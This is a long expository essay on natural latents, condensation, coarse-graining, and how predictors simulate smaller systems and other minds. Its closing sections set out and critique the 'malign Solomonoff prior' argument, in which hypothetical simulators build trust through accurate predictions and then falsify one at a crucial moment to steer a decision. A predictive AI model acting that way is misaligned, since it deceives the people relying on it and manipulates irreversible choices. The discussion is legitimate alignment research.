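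Rule 184 is a toy model of traffic in which black cells are cars that move right whenever the next space is free. With blocks of two, the new cells distinguish empty road, moving traffic and jams, which looks like something a person would choose. In larger blocks, the number of cars isn't always enough for an exact law. A block of ten cells has only 11 possible car counts, but the coarse-graining that Israeli and Goldenfeld found has 21 states, so it must distinguish between some blocks with the same number of cars. A driver would accept using the density alone, even if the predictions were occasionally wrong.

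Rule 110 shows how little a valid coarse-graining may reveal. It can carry out any computation that a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for predicting its long-term behaviour. But the five-cell pattern in the table can appear only in the starting row, so an observer who checks only for that pattern can predict perfectly that it will be absent from every later row. The 240 successes include trivial cases of this kind, including rule 54, whose moving patterns gave the transformers so much to learn.

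The search failed for rule 30, which those transformers had treated as noise, and for rules 45, 106 and 154. It also failed for the versions of these four rules with left and right or black and white exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that larger blocks would work, because the tables describing how blocks change have low Kolmogorov complexity. The table for blocks of four cells takes 16,384 bits to write out, but a short program can compute it from the eight bits of an elementary rule. The table therefore has many regularities that a coarse-graining can exploit. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a valid two-colour coarse-graining, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules.

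In further experiments, success became more likely as the complexity of the table fell relative to its length. Israeli and Goldenfeld haven't proved that this connection holds in general, but it gives some reason to expect that worlds with simple laws also have exact large-scale laws. It gives much less reason to expect that learners will pick the same ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of coarse-graining is partly objective and partly subjective, because the system determines which are valid and the observer's interests determine which of those to use.

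### Distance between people

*Natural Abstractions* attributes the loss of detail over long distances partly to locality, because information has to pass through many noisy layers. Concepts such as money and trust don't come with a grid for measuring distance, and in social life there can be few layers between distant people. One phone call can connect people on different continents, and a private remark may reach the person it affects most before it reaches people in the next room.

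The telephone theorem fits money fairly well because it requires a sequence of layers but not physical distance. A bank transfer passes through several computers, each of which checks for errors, and the amount normally arrives exactly as sent. Apart from fees, the sum leaving one account must match the sum entering the other. Total money isn't conserved as energy is, since banks create deposits when they lend, but individual records are very stable. A learner with no human background would probably track account balances if it had to predict payments. It might still lack much of what people mean by money, such as the expectation that strangers will accept it.

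Trust has no such ledger. Anna's trust in Ben may depend on one broken promise that only the two of them know about, and that trust may decide whether their companies merge. An average over the town might be a good predictor of how many people lend money to their neighbours, much as magnetisation summarises a block of spins, but it would lose the promise and would not describe Anna's trust in Ben. Reputation is closer to the pieces of string, because many people hold imperfect copies of the same information and the average can outlast any single copy. Averaging works only while the errors are mostly independent, and a false rumour gives everyone the same error.

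Even in physics, the way we divide a system into parts affects how much information the parts share. Lang, Jenner and Chan consider two particles that tend to be on the same side of a line, so the position of either one gives information about the other. But if we describe the same pair by its centre and the distance between the particles, those two numbers may share no information. There is one obvious way to divide spins on a grid into parts, but there are several for people. The method of Gökmen and colleagues needs only samples, and they have also tried it on a system out of equilibrium, so someone could apply it to records of loans or messages. They would first have to decide who belongs to the same block and who counts as far away, and grouping people by family, employer or town could produce three different summaries.

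## When are two learners guaranteed to find the same variables?

Suppose two learners divide the world into the same parts and make all the same predictions about them. Wentworth and Lorell worked out when one learner can be certain that its latent variable is a function of the other's, even without knowing which latent variable the other uses.

### Mediators and redundant variables

Suppose a coin toss decides whether two packs of cards both have red backs or both have blue backs. Two people then draw one card each, from different packs. Let X₁ be the front and back of the first card, and X₂ the front and back of the second.

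A latent M mediates between the two cards if they are independent once M is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) P(X₂ | M).

The colour of the backs is a mediator. The colour together with the day's weather is also a mediator, because a mediator may contain irrelevant information. The whole first card is a mediator too, because someone who already knows the first card can't learn anything more about the second by looking at the first again.

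A variable R is redundant if either part alone is enough to determine it:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of the backs is redundant because either card shows it, but the suit of the first card isn't, because the second card doesn't show it. A natural latent is a variable that is redundant and also mediates, and the colour of the backs meets both conditions.

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Everything the two parts share has to pass through the mediator, and a redundant variable is something they share. The proof takes only a few lines. Fix a value of M, and let p be the probability that R then equals some value r. R equals r exactly when f₁(X₁) does, and also exactly when f₂(X₂) does, so each of these two events has probability p. Given M they are independent, so the probability that both happen is p². But they always happen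 together, so

p = p².

The only solutions are 0 and 1, which means that M settles whether R equals r.

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable because, as a mediator, it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label their values.

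### Translating between Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob have models that give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂. Their latents may differ, but each must mediate between X₁ and X₂, meaning that it fully explains the connection between them. Alice wants a latent that can be worked out from Bob's. A natural latent is enough, because it is redundant, meaning that it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and Bob's latent is a mediator.

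No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant. If Alice's latent in the card example included the suit of the first card, Bob could use the second card as his latent, and nobody could recover the suit from that card.

The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but the reverse holds only if Bob's latent is also natural, since his may contain far more than hers. It also puts no limit on the length of the function that translates his latent into hers. Bob's latent might be like the simulated forest, from which no short function picks out a tree, so the theorem doesn't show that he has Alice's concept even in the weakest sense.

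The theorem also doesn't determine which set of labels to use. If a gear's rotation speed and temperature together form a natural latent over two parts of the gear, so do the two blends of them.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why learners might use natural latents even when translation isn't a goal. A learner that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel tends to use the smallest mediator. A learner that can't rely on any single input tends to track what many inputs have in common. Both arguments are plausible for learners with limited resources, but neither is a theorem.

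### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent, meaning a quantity that can be determined with certainty from either variable alone and that leaves the two independent once its value is known. For example, the heights of a mother and daughter are correlated, but no interesting fact can be determined with certainty from each height alone. Their shared genes and upbringing might account for the correlation, but neither height is enough to determine them.

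In practice, most interesting natural latents are approximate. The redundancy error is the number of bits of R that remain uncertain after seeing one part, and the mediation error is the number of bits the parts still share once M is known. If these errors are at most ε_red and ε_med, then for two parts

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In a gas at equilibrium, any fairly large chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, molecular chaos makes distant chunks nearly independent, so temperature is approximately natural. Similarly, if a process keeps one component of its state fixed while thoroughly scrambling the rest, that component is approximately natural between an early state and a late one.

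How redundant a variable is depends on how the data is divided into parts. A single roll of a biased die gives little information about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant across 1,000 separate rolls. It is much closer to redundant across two batches of 500. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* points out that redundancy over two or three parts is enough to match two agents' latents.

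Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since the flips are independent once it is known. The first median is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same one.

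Wentworth and Lorell summed over all 1,001² combinations of head counts and found that 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median remain after seeing the second batch. A rough estimate gives about the same figure. A batch locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of about 6%, and the uncertainty is then about one bit. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty left about the median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the bound improves to 0.058 bits.

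The median isn't a natural latent because it is a poor mediator. It accounts for only about 0.94 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. Carol could instead divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bands and record which one contains the first batch's share of heads. This summary has a redundancy error of about 0.4 bits and a mediation error of about 1 bit. Narrower bands would capture more of the shared information, but the two batches' shares of heads would fall in different bands more often. Even in this very simple case, the best summary is only approximately a natural latent.

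### Latents that contain noise

The exact bias of the coin can't be redundant in this sense, because it may have infinitely many digits and no batch of flips determines them all. An earlier, more lenient definition required only that once we have seen one part, the other adds almost nothing to what we know about the latent. The bias comes closer to meeting this condition, since the second batch adds only about half a bit. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that meet the earlier definition stochastic, because they can contain random noise unrelated to the data. They call a latent deterministic if each part determines it.

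The translation theorem is much cleaner for deterministic latents, so it would help to know that a good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does. This is easy to show in the exact case. The values of X₁ and X₂ fall into matching blocks, like red-backed and blue-backed cards, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had also proved the approximate case, but they later reported a fatal flaw in the proof. They had replaced the latent with a fresh sample from its distribution given one part, and wrongly assumed that this could never increase the errors much.

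Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who had found the mistake, looked for another proof. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* gives a partial result. If a latent is any function of the two parts together, the uncertainty about it after seeing one part is at most the remaining uncertainty about the other part. This bound is useful only when each part nearly determines the other. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a new proof of the full claim a year after the original.

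A commenter on the new proof described a stronger claim that fails. The claim is that any stochastic latent can be replaced by a deterministic one that mediates at least as well and whose redundancy error is at most a constant factor larger. The counterexample is a stochastic latent that gives a useful summary one time in a thousand and is otherwise blank. It mediates very slightly better than no latent at all, and its redundancy error is tiny because it is nearly always blank. A deterministic latent that mediates at least as well can't be blank, so it has the full redundancy error of a summary every time. We can make the ratio between the two redundancy errors as large as we like by making the summaries rarer. The problem disappears if the deterministic latent may mediate slightly worse, so a theorem that limits the total error can still hold.

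### Almost the same predictions

The translation theorem still approximately holds when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail badly when the learners disagree slightly about the data. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are files of 1,000 random bits each. Alice thinks they are almost certainly copies of each other, with a 1 in 1,024 chance that they are unrelated. Bob reverses these probabilities. Whoever is wrong needs only about ten more bits than the other to encode the files, out of a total of 1,000 or 2,000.

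Alice's natural latent is the content of the shared file. Bob's is empty because he expects the files to have nothing in common. Both latents have errors of only about one bit, yet they differ by 1,000 bits. The difference between the latents grows in proportion to file length, while the difference between Alice's and Bob's predictions can grow as slowly as the logarithm of that length. So the difference between two learners' latents can exceed any fixed multiple of the difference between their predictions.

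Seeing the two files would settle this disagreement. But two trained learners can have nearly the same average score and still make different predictions in situations that were rare in training. The theorem doesn't guarantee a translation between their latents in those situations.

### Ordering an unfamiliar drink

A July 2024 version of the theorem for Kolmogorov complexity uses no probabilities. It starts with a customer in a foreign bar who points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, the customer says yes, and the right drink arrives. Suppose both are Solomonoff inductors. They have agreed on a category after one or two examples, although drinks can be sorted in many ways. If the customer had sorted them by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer might have pointed to a blue drink and received a pink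 one.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be strings that describe the individual drinks. The two conditions become:

- **Mediation.** A string M and a separate string φᵢ for each drink together form nearly the shortest description of all the drinks at once. A fixed computer turns M and φᵢ into xᵢ.
- **Redundancy.** For every drink xᵢ, a string R and some string ψᵢ together form nearly the shortest description of that drink on its own.

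M has to contain everything that two or more drinks have in common, because otherwise several of the φᵢ would repeat it. M may also contain much more, and could even describe every drink in full, with each φᵢ giving only a drink's place in the list. R can contain only what every drink has in common, because anything else would waste bits in describing some of them, and R could be empty.

If these descriptions are within ε and ε′ bits of the shortest possible, then

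K(R | M) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(R | M) is the complexity of R given M, and x is all the drinks together. The logarithm covers bookkeeping, such as marking where one string ends and the next begins. The proof carries over the steps of an earlier one for probabilities, in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. As before, a string that meets both conditions is a natural latent, and each of two natural latents determines the other. This time the translation is a short program, which the probabilistic theorem doesn't guarantee, although the program might take far too long to run.

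The customer and the bartender still have to sort the drinks into groups. Suppose there are eight drinks, and one string is natural over drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7, another over 3 and 4, and a third over 6 and 8. Suppose also that drinks in different groups share no information, so describing the groups together saves no bits. There is then only one way to sort them, because two drinks must go in the same group exactly when they share information. Within each group, the customer's natural latent and the bartender's are the same up to a short program. To make another drink of the first type, the bartender combines that group's string with new random detail. The customer can then use their own string to describe the new drink about as briefly as the old ones.

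Real drinks overlap. Beer shares malted barley with whisky, whisky shares oak casks with brandy, and brandy shares grapes with wine. Because of this chain, the sorting rule puts all four in one group, and the group has no natural latent that explains the overlaps. The intended remedy has both inductors describe each drink given what they already know about drinks, which removes much of the shared information. But they must then have the same background knowledge, and it's unclear how they came to organise it in the same way. Nobody has worked out how much overlap the sorting rule can tolerate.

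The theorem also assumes that both inductors use the same computer. If they don't, ε and ε′ grow by the length of an interpreter. A one-megabyte interpreter is about eight million bits long, so the bound would be useless for any category whose shared string is shorter than that. The inductors must also already divide the world into individual drinks in the same way, which is much of what we might have hoped to explain.

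A reviewer of the result said that it lacked rigorous examples and a proof that such latents exist. Artificial examples are easy to find. If every string consists of the same million random bits followed by a million random bits of its own, the shared half is a natural latent. It is harder to show that anything similar holds for descriptions of real objects. The reviewer also thought the result might be related to sophistication, a measure that also separates structure from noise. The reviewer added that which categories are worth having depends partly on what an agent cares about.

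Another reader asked whether a natural latent for many drinks must also be one for any two of them. Two drinks might share something that the rest lack, and the latent would then fail to mediate between them. The reply was that the full set then has no natural latent, because anything two drinks share must be common to all of them. This is a severe restriction, since the categories people use usually have some features that only a few members share.

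### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, allows different latents for different groups of variables. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with the analogy of an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, putting the equations in their own notebook with both tags means the clerk fetches only one copy for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

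In the mathematical version, the answers are called given variables and the notebooks are called latents. Each latent contributes to a particular set of given variables, and the latents that contribute to a variable must be enough to reconstruct it. The score for any set of given variables is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to at least one of them, counting only the information each latent adds to the latents that contribute to all the same variables and at least one more. This score is never lower than the joint entropy of the variables in the set. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set.

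In a small example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a coin toss decides whether a three-word text is about animals or tools. Each word is then chosen at random from two options for that topic, such as "cat" and "dog" for animals. The text contains four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word.

| Where the topic is stored | Bits read for words 1 and 2 | Bits read for words 2 and 3 | Bits read for all three |
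|---|---|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Once, for words 2 and 3 only | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Once, for all three words | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last arrangement reaches the minimum every time. The topic is also a natural latent here, because any one word is enough to identify it and the words are independent given the topic.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) compares the two theories. In a perfect condensation, every latent must be a function of any single variable it contributes to, which is the redundancy condition again. The latents must also satisfy certain independence conditions, in which latents that cover larger sets come first. A natural latent, together with whatever is particular to each variable, forms a simple condensation with one shared level. Conversely, all the latents that contribute to more than one variable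 in a set together form a weak natural latent, which can be recovered from all but one of the variables. If almost nothing is shared among only some of the variables, there is a single latent that can be recovered from any one of them.

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree on certain collections of latents, though not necessarily on individual latents. Each collection consists of one latent and all the latents that cover larger sets containing its own. Corresponding collections in the two condensations determine each other. The agreement theorem for natural latents is the special case with only one shared level.

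This might help with the spinning gear. Suppose several cameras record only the rotation speed and several thermometers record only the temperature. The two quantities then belong to different sets. A learner that stored two blends of them would have to read both blends to answer a question about a single thermometer, which would worsen its score. Condensation can therefore rule out the blends, provided the given variables separate the two quantities. Demski (2026) points out in *Condensation and relevance* that both theories have to assume the agents already agree on these few variables.

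Some data have no perfect or nearly perfect condensation. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a third variable records whether the results match. Any two of the three variables are independent, so the only latent that is a function of each separately is one that never changes. Each variable therefore needs its own latent, for a total of three bits, but the minimum is two because any two of the variables determine the third.

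The result also depends on how clerks fetch notebooks. If visitors asked only one question at a time and storage space didn't matter, the most efficient system would give each question its own compressed answer, with no shared concepts. Demski considers the retrieval rules artificial. He also notes that the theory ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks, so a short notebook that needs a thousand years of calculation scores better than a slightly longer one that can be used at once.

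### When latents don't match one to one

Requiring each variable on its own to reveal every latent above it is too strict for most data. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes requiring only that any large enough group of the variables a latent contributes to nearly determine that latent. For example, suppose each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice, picked from a large collection of dice with unknown biases. One observation gives little information about either die's bias, but many observations involving the same die reveal it. If two learners both satisfy this looser condition, their latents should match one to one, as long as the sets of variables those latents contribute to are different enough from one another.

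The pairing fails when there is no clear gap between scales. In a picture of a tree, one latent might give the tree's rough position and shape, and another might give the shape of a branch. If the branch is large, a learner can't determine the tree's shape without information about the branch, so the two latents overlap.

In a random walk, for example, a walker steps left or right at random each second. One learner describes the walk by the walker's position halfway through, then by the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Another does the same but divides each stretch of time at different moments. Both descriptions capture the dependence between earlier and later positions exactly, yet none of the large-scale variables need match. Still, each position in one description can be predicted fairly well from a few positions in the other. Eisenstat wants to know whether the same is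 true of two renormalization schemes for an Ising magnet near its critical temperature. This is still an open problem.

If human and machine concepts are related in this way, translation is possible, but no single machine variable will mean "tree". Translating the concept would require finding the right small group of variables and working out how to combine them.

Kirchner made a first attempt to apply condensation to neural networks by scoring features extracted from small language models. In one test with artificial data, seven hidden yes-or-no facts each affected several of eight positions in a sequence. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's activity into features that are mostly inactive, got 86% of the way to the score of the true facts. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the activity varies most, did much worse.

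The ranking reversed when the shared information was which of 50 words had appeared first. The autoencoder's best features each detected a single word, so the few that counted towards the score gave no information about most of the other words. The older method's features divided the 50 words into broad groups, which conveyed more information in the same number of bits. The score therefore depends on both what the network has learned and whether a method's features have the same form as the information they are supposed to capture.

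These tests compare ways of describing one network. They don't show whether two good descriptions agree, as the central claim of Eisenstat's theorem says they should. Kirchner suggested training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they assign the same concepts to the same positions, but hadn't yet done so.

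## When does a predictor simulate a smaller system inside its world?

Natural latents and condensation describe facts that several observations share, such as the colour on the backs of two cards. To predict that a calculator will show 1,591 after someone types 37 × 43, a learner also needs the rules of arithmetic. A sub-simulation is a part of a learner's model that runs the rules of a smaller system in the world it predicts, such as a computer or a person.

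Computers, brains and institutions all store information and update it in fairly regular ways. A bank, for example, keeps a balance for each account and adds interest once a month. A learner that stores the balance and the interest rate can predict years of statements for an untouched account without modelling the bank's staff or machines. The same rules cover millions of accounts, so the learner needs to describe the rules only once. People are harder to describe with short rules, but predicting them still means keeping track of what they have read, because someone who reads a timetable in the morning may act on it in the evening.

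### A computer that runs rule 30

Suppose a camera films a computer screen. The computer runs rule 30, the cellular automaton whose output Finzi and colleagues' transformers treated as noise, on a ring of 1,000 cells. Once a second, it runs 48 steps and shows the resulting row. A learner that knows the program can run rule 30 directly. It could instead simulate the electronics, tracking every transistor in a processor with perhaps a billion transistors and three billion clock cycles a second. The sizes below are rough guesses.

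| | Running the program | Simulating the electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 10,000 bits for the rule, the starting row and the layout of the screen | A billion bits at one bit per transistor, plus the contents of memory, which include the program |
| Computing per second of video | 48,000 cell updates and about a million steps to draw the pixels | About 3 × 10^18 transistor updates |
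| When the hardware fails | Gives wrong predictions until the learner adds an exception | Predicts the effects of a fault once the learner knows where it is |

Listing a row as noise takes 1,000 bits, so the program starts to save bits after about ten rows. As with trees, a learner with unlimited time could do all this with the physics program alone, so the sub-simulation helps only a learner that can't simulate the physics in time.

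A hardware fault needn't make the learner give up the program. Suppose faults occur about once in a million rows, or every 12 days. A learner that allows for faults at this rate loses only about 1.4 bits over a million normal rows. When a fault occurs, the learner loses about 20 bits, plus whatever it takes to describe the new screen. If the fault leaves one cell of the ring permanently black, describing the exception takes about ten bits for the cell's position and a few more for its colour, and the learner can keep running the rule.

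To predict what happens when a computer's battery runs out, the learner needs to know about batteries and whether anyone is likely to plug in the charger. Simulating the circuits alone wouldn't be enough. Modelling the electronics makes most sense for someone who repairs computers, because one circuit diagram can explain many faults.

### Inputs from outside

Faults aside, nothing outside the program affects the rows, so the program is causally closed and can run alone. A word processor isn't closed, because what it shows depends on the keys someone presses. To simulate it, the learner has to feed in the keystrokes as they arrive, and if it can't observe the keyboard, it also has to predict the typist.

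Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, study systems that send each other messages in a loop. They describe each one as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that turns inputs into outputs. Given an input x and a current state r, it has fixed probabilities

P(y, r′ | x, r)

for its output y and next state r′. An observer who sees every message can update a belief state for each machine separately, because the messages carry all the influence that one machine has on the other. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the observer's beliefs about the two machines start out independent, they stay independent.

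Separate beliefs about each agent take far fewer numbers to store than one joint belief. In one experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on messages that agents passed around a ring, as in the game of telephone. Each agent had three hidden states and three possible actions, or nine combinations. A joint belief state for N agents takes 9^N − 1 numbers, while separate ones take 8N. For five agents, that is 59,048 numbers for the joint belief and 40 for the separate ones. The transformers used about as many dimensions as the separate beliefs needed. In a two-agent experiment, the researchers replaced a network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the ones that fitted the substituted belief, so it was using these representations. The method did not work for every process.

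Hiding one agent's actions removed much of the advantage. In another two-agent system, the best possible belief state grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the trained networks also used more dimensions in all ten comparisons. An observer that misses some messages has to guess them, so its guess about one agent's state depends on its guess about the other's. A learner may therefore find it easier to model a person separately from their surroundings if it sees what the person sees and does.

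These were small networks trained on artificial data. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of sequences can be described as two agents in a loop, so finding such a description isn't evidence that the data came from two agents. The same data may allow several descriptions, and it is still unclear which one a network will favour.

### One simplicity prior for physics and programs

A learner often has to guess which program a computer is running. It could use the same simplicity prior for this as for the laws of physics. Some people who debate Solomonoff induction have suggested that roughly the same Occam's razor works for physics, brains and the things brains make. This is plausible up to a point. Programmers have limited time and reuse what they can, so much of what they write has a short description in some language.

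That language may be very different from one that suits physics. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of the programming language Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write nearly any program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and run it with a built-in command.

A learner whose language suits physics can do something similar by storing a Python interpreter. If the interpreter takes eight million bits and shortens the description of each Python program by 10,000 bits, storing it shortens the total description once the world contains more than 800 such programs. The same prior can therefore work at several levels, as long as the learner measures the length of each new description given what it has already stored.

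This works less well for minds. A lifetime of memories takes a long program to describe in any interpreter. Brains also have to think in real time, so a prior that ignores running time would give too much weight to methods of reasoning that are simple but too slow for a brain to use.

### Predicting a writer

Suppose a letter begins "I'll meet you at the station at". The next word depends on when the writer thinks the train arrives, and the writer may be wrong. A text predictor therefore benefits from storing the writer's beliefs separately from the facts. If the writer is a novelist, the predictor may also need the beliefs of a character whom the novelist has deliberately misinformed. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) gives a more general argument that, because other minds are part of the world, a system that models the world well should in principle model minds well.

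A learner can predict the screen without modelling transistors, and it might likewise predict a writer from a few variables, such as what the writer knows and wants. The argument therefore doesn't require it to simulate a brain. Xu lists four ways to predict what someone will type by literal simulation: simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, the universe from its beginning, or another universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. No language model has the computing power for any of these, so we have to look inside models to find out what they do instead.

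### Games, scenes and beliefs

Early evidence came from the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves without showing it a board. Other researchers later used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with over 99% accuracy, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts. Changing the board encoded in this activity changed the predicted moves to match, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts as strong evidence that the network used the encoded board to predict moves.

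More recent work tests whether language models can follow a game of chess. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing the legal moves in the position a model describes with those in the true position. The comparison needs no access to the model's internals, and it penalizes mistakes according to how much they change what can happen next. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides ten million games for testing whether different architectures can track the exact board. A correct answer on these tests shows that a model can work out the position when asked, but not that it does so whenever it predicts a move.

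Psychologists test reasoning about beliefs with stories in which someone looks away while an object moves. The reader has to say where that person will look for it. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined how the language models Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B answer such questions. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They recorded each head's output on one version of a story, inserted it while the model read another version, and measured how far the answer shifted.

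In Qwen, one group of attention heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, responded to whether the character's belief still matched the world. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the location. When Sahin and colleagues removed the mismatch signal from stories about false beliefs, the later heads shifted from the object's old location to its current one. Largely the same later heads retrieved locations in stories without characters, so this part of the process tracks the scene described in the story rather than a character's mind.

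The heads that detect a mismatch aren't specific to minds either. Sahin and colleagues also tested stories about a photograph taken before the object moved, and Python code in which one list was an independent copy of another or a second name for it. Largely the same heads mattered in these tasks as in the belief stories. A mismatch signal taken from the photograph stories changed answers about beliefs slightly more than one taken from the belief stories. Transfer was weaker in other directions. On the code task, the signal from the belief stories had only 36% of the effect of the code task's own signal.

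These models therefore seem to use a general concept of a record that may be out of date, and to treat beliefs as one example of it. People can understand that concept, but human brains seem to handle beliefs more separately. Sahin and colleagues note that the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Their experiments don't rule out that the models also have some mechanism specific to beliefs.

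Language models sometimes fail to distinguish what a person believes from what is true. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a model that has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey and is then told that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is, and "New Jersey" when asked where James believes it is. Such errors appeared in the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, Pythia and OLMo families.

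According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and colleagues found that models' internal representations of characters' beliefs improved with model size but changed with irrelevant details of the prompt. Representations of the story's facts were more stable. GPT-4o, an older model, fell to 9% accuracy on stories that Sclar and colleagues designed to be difficult. Adults also fail some altered versions of these tasks, so such errors don't by themselves show that a model lacks the concept of belief.

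### Short hypotheses with reasoners inside

The last of Xu's four ways to predict a typist, simulating a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, might be the shortest. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this makes the Solomonoff prior "malign". Xu sets out the argument in more detail:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves.
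2. Some of the inhabitants work out that their universe is simple, so it has a large weight in the Solomonoff prior.
3. They look for other universes where someone is using this prior to make an important decision.
4. They predict that person's data and write the predictions wherever a simple output rule would read them.
5. Their program gains weight while the predictions are correct. At a crucial moment, they change a prediction to get the decision they want.

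Simulating deceptive inhabitants doesn't take a longer program than simulating honest ones, because the deception comes from their own reasoning and doesn't have to be written in separately.

Xu estimates that the program could be about 16 bytes (128 bits) long, but considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The estimate includes Conway's Game of Life, which takes only a few bytes in some programming languages, plus a small starting pattern and an output rule. It relies on a guess that such a small pattern could lead to intelligent life.

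### The cost in bits

The simulators' program has to compete with one that simulates our own physics. Besides the physics, that program needs up to 900 bits for the camera's address and additional bits for the rule that reads its pixels. The simulators also have to single out their target. If they divide their efforts equally among 2^k targets, each target gets a fraction 2^−k of their program's weight, which is equivalent to adding k bits to its length.

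But the simulators can ignore most of the places an address could specify, such as points inside stars, and consider only predictors that affect important decisions. Xu guesses that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies their weight by a billion to a trillion, equivalent to saving 30 to 40 bits.

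In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) reduces the question to whether specifying the simulators' laws of physics takes more bits than locating our predictor within our own universe, and finds the answer unclear. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world, so it gives no special weight to hypotheses in which the data come from a machine's sensors, and the simulators can exploit this.

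Wyeth still thinks the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the simulators must evolve fairly early, care about other universes, have plenty of spare computing power and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Even a condition with a one-in-1,000 chance of being met would reduce the simulators' advantage by only ten bits, but together the conditions could cancel it.

The bound on a mixture's total loss gives some protection too. If the correct physics program takes 100,000 bits, the bound allows up to 10,000 errors of about ten bits each. A ten-bit error means assigning a probability of about one in 1,000 to what then happens. One commenter on Wyeth's essay found the bound reassuring, but another replied that a hypothesis with goals could make its false predictions only when they matter most. A single false prediction might be enough for the simulators if it led somebody to do something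 irreversible.

### The cost in time

Solomonoff induction doesn't penalize slow programs, but the simulators have to take running time into account. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can calculate it or simulate someone who does. The simulators could instead study people who use a practical approximation. But such an approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that has to run until life evolves and then simulates another universe is extremely slow.

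Self-reference is also a problem, because the approximation would have to include the simulators' own universe among its hypotheses. A copy of that universe inside the simulation would run more slowly than the original, so the simulators could never use it to see their own output in advance.

One commenter answered that people often influence processes they can't reproduce. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* similarly argues that a hypothesis could reason abstractly about what simulators would do without running their universe. This reasoning might be fast enough that a penalty on running time wouldn't rule out the hypothesis.

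However, if a hypothesis can't run long enough for intelligence to evolve, it has to contain the reasoning from the start, which takes many more bits than a 16-byte universe. Wyeth argues that a program that has to specify intelligence could use the same bits to locate the predictor in our own universe. Time limits therefore weaken the original argument considerably, though a learner that can reason about simulators might still come to believe in them. According to Matolcsi (2024), the argument doesn't need Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one.

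### Looking for one's own code

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposes changing what a hypothesis describes. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that a standard learner's hypotheses must predict its own observations, so each needs a "bridge rule" that translates physics into sensor readings. These rules are long, and the simulators gain their advantage by offering a shorter one.

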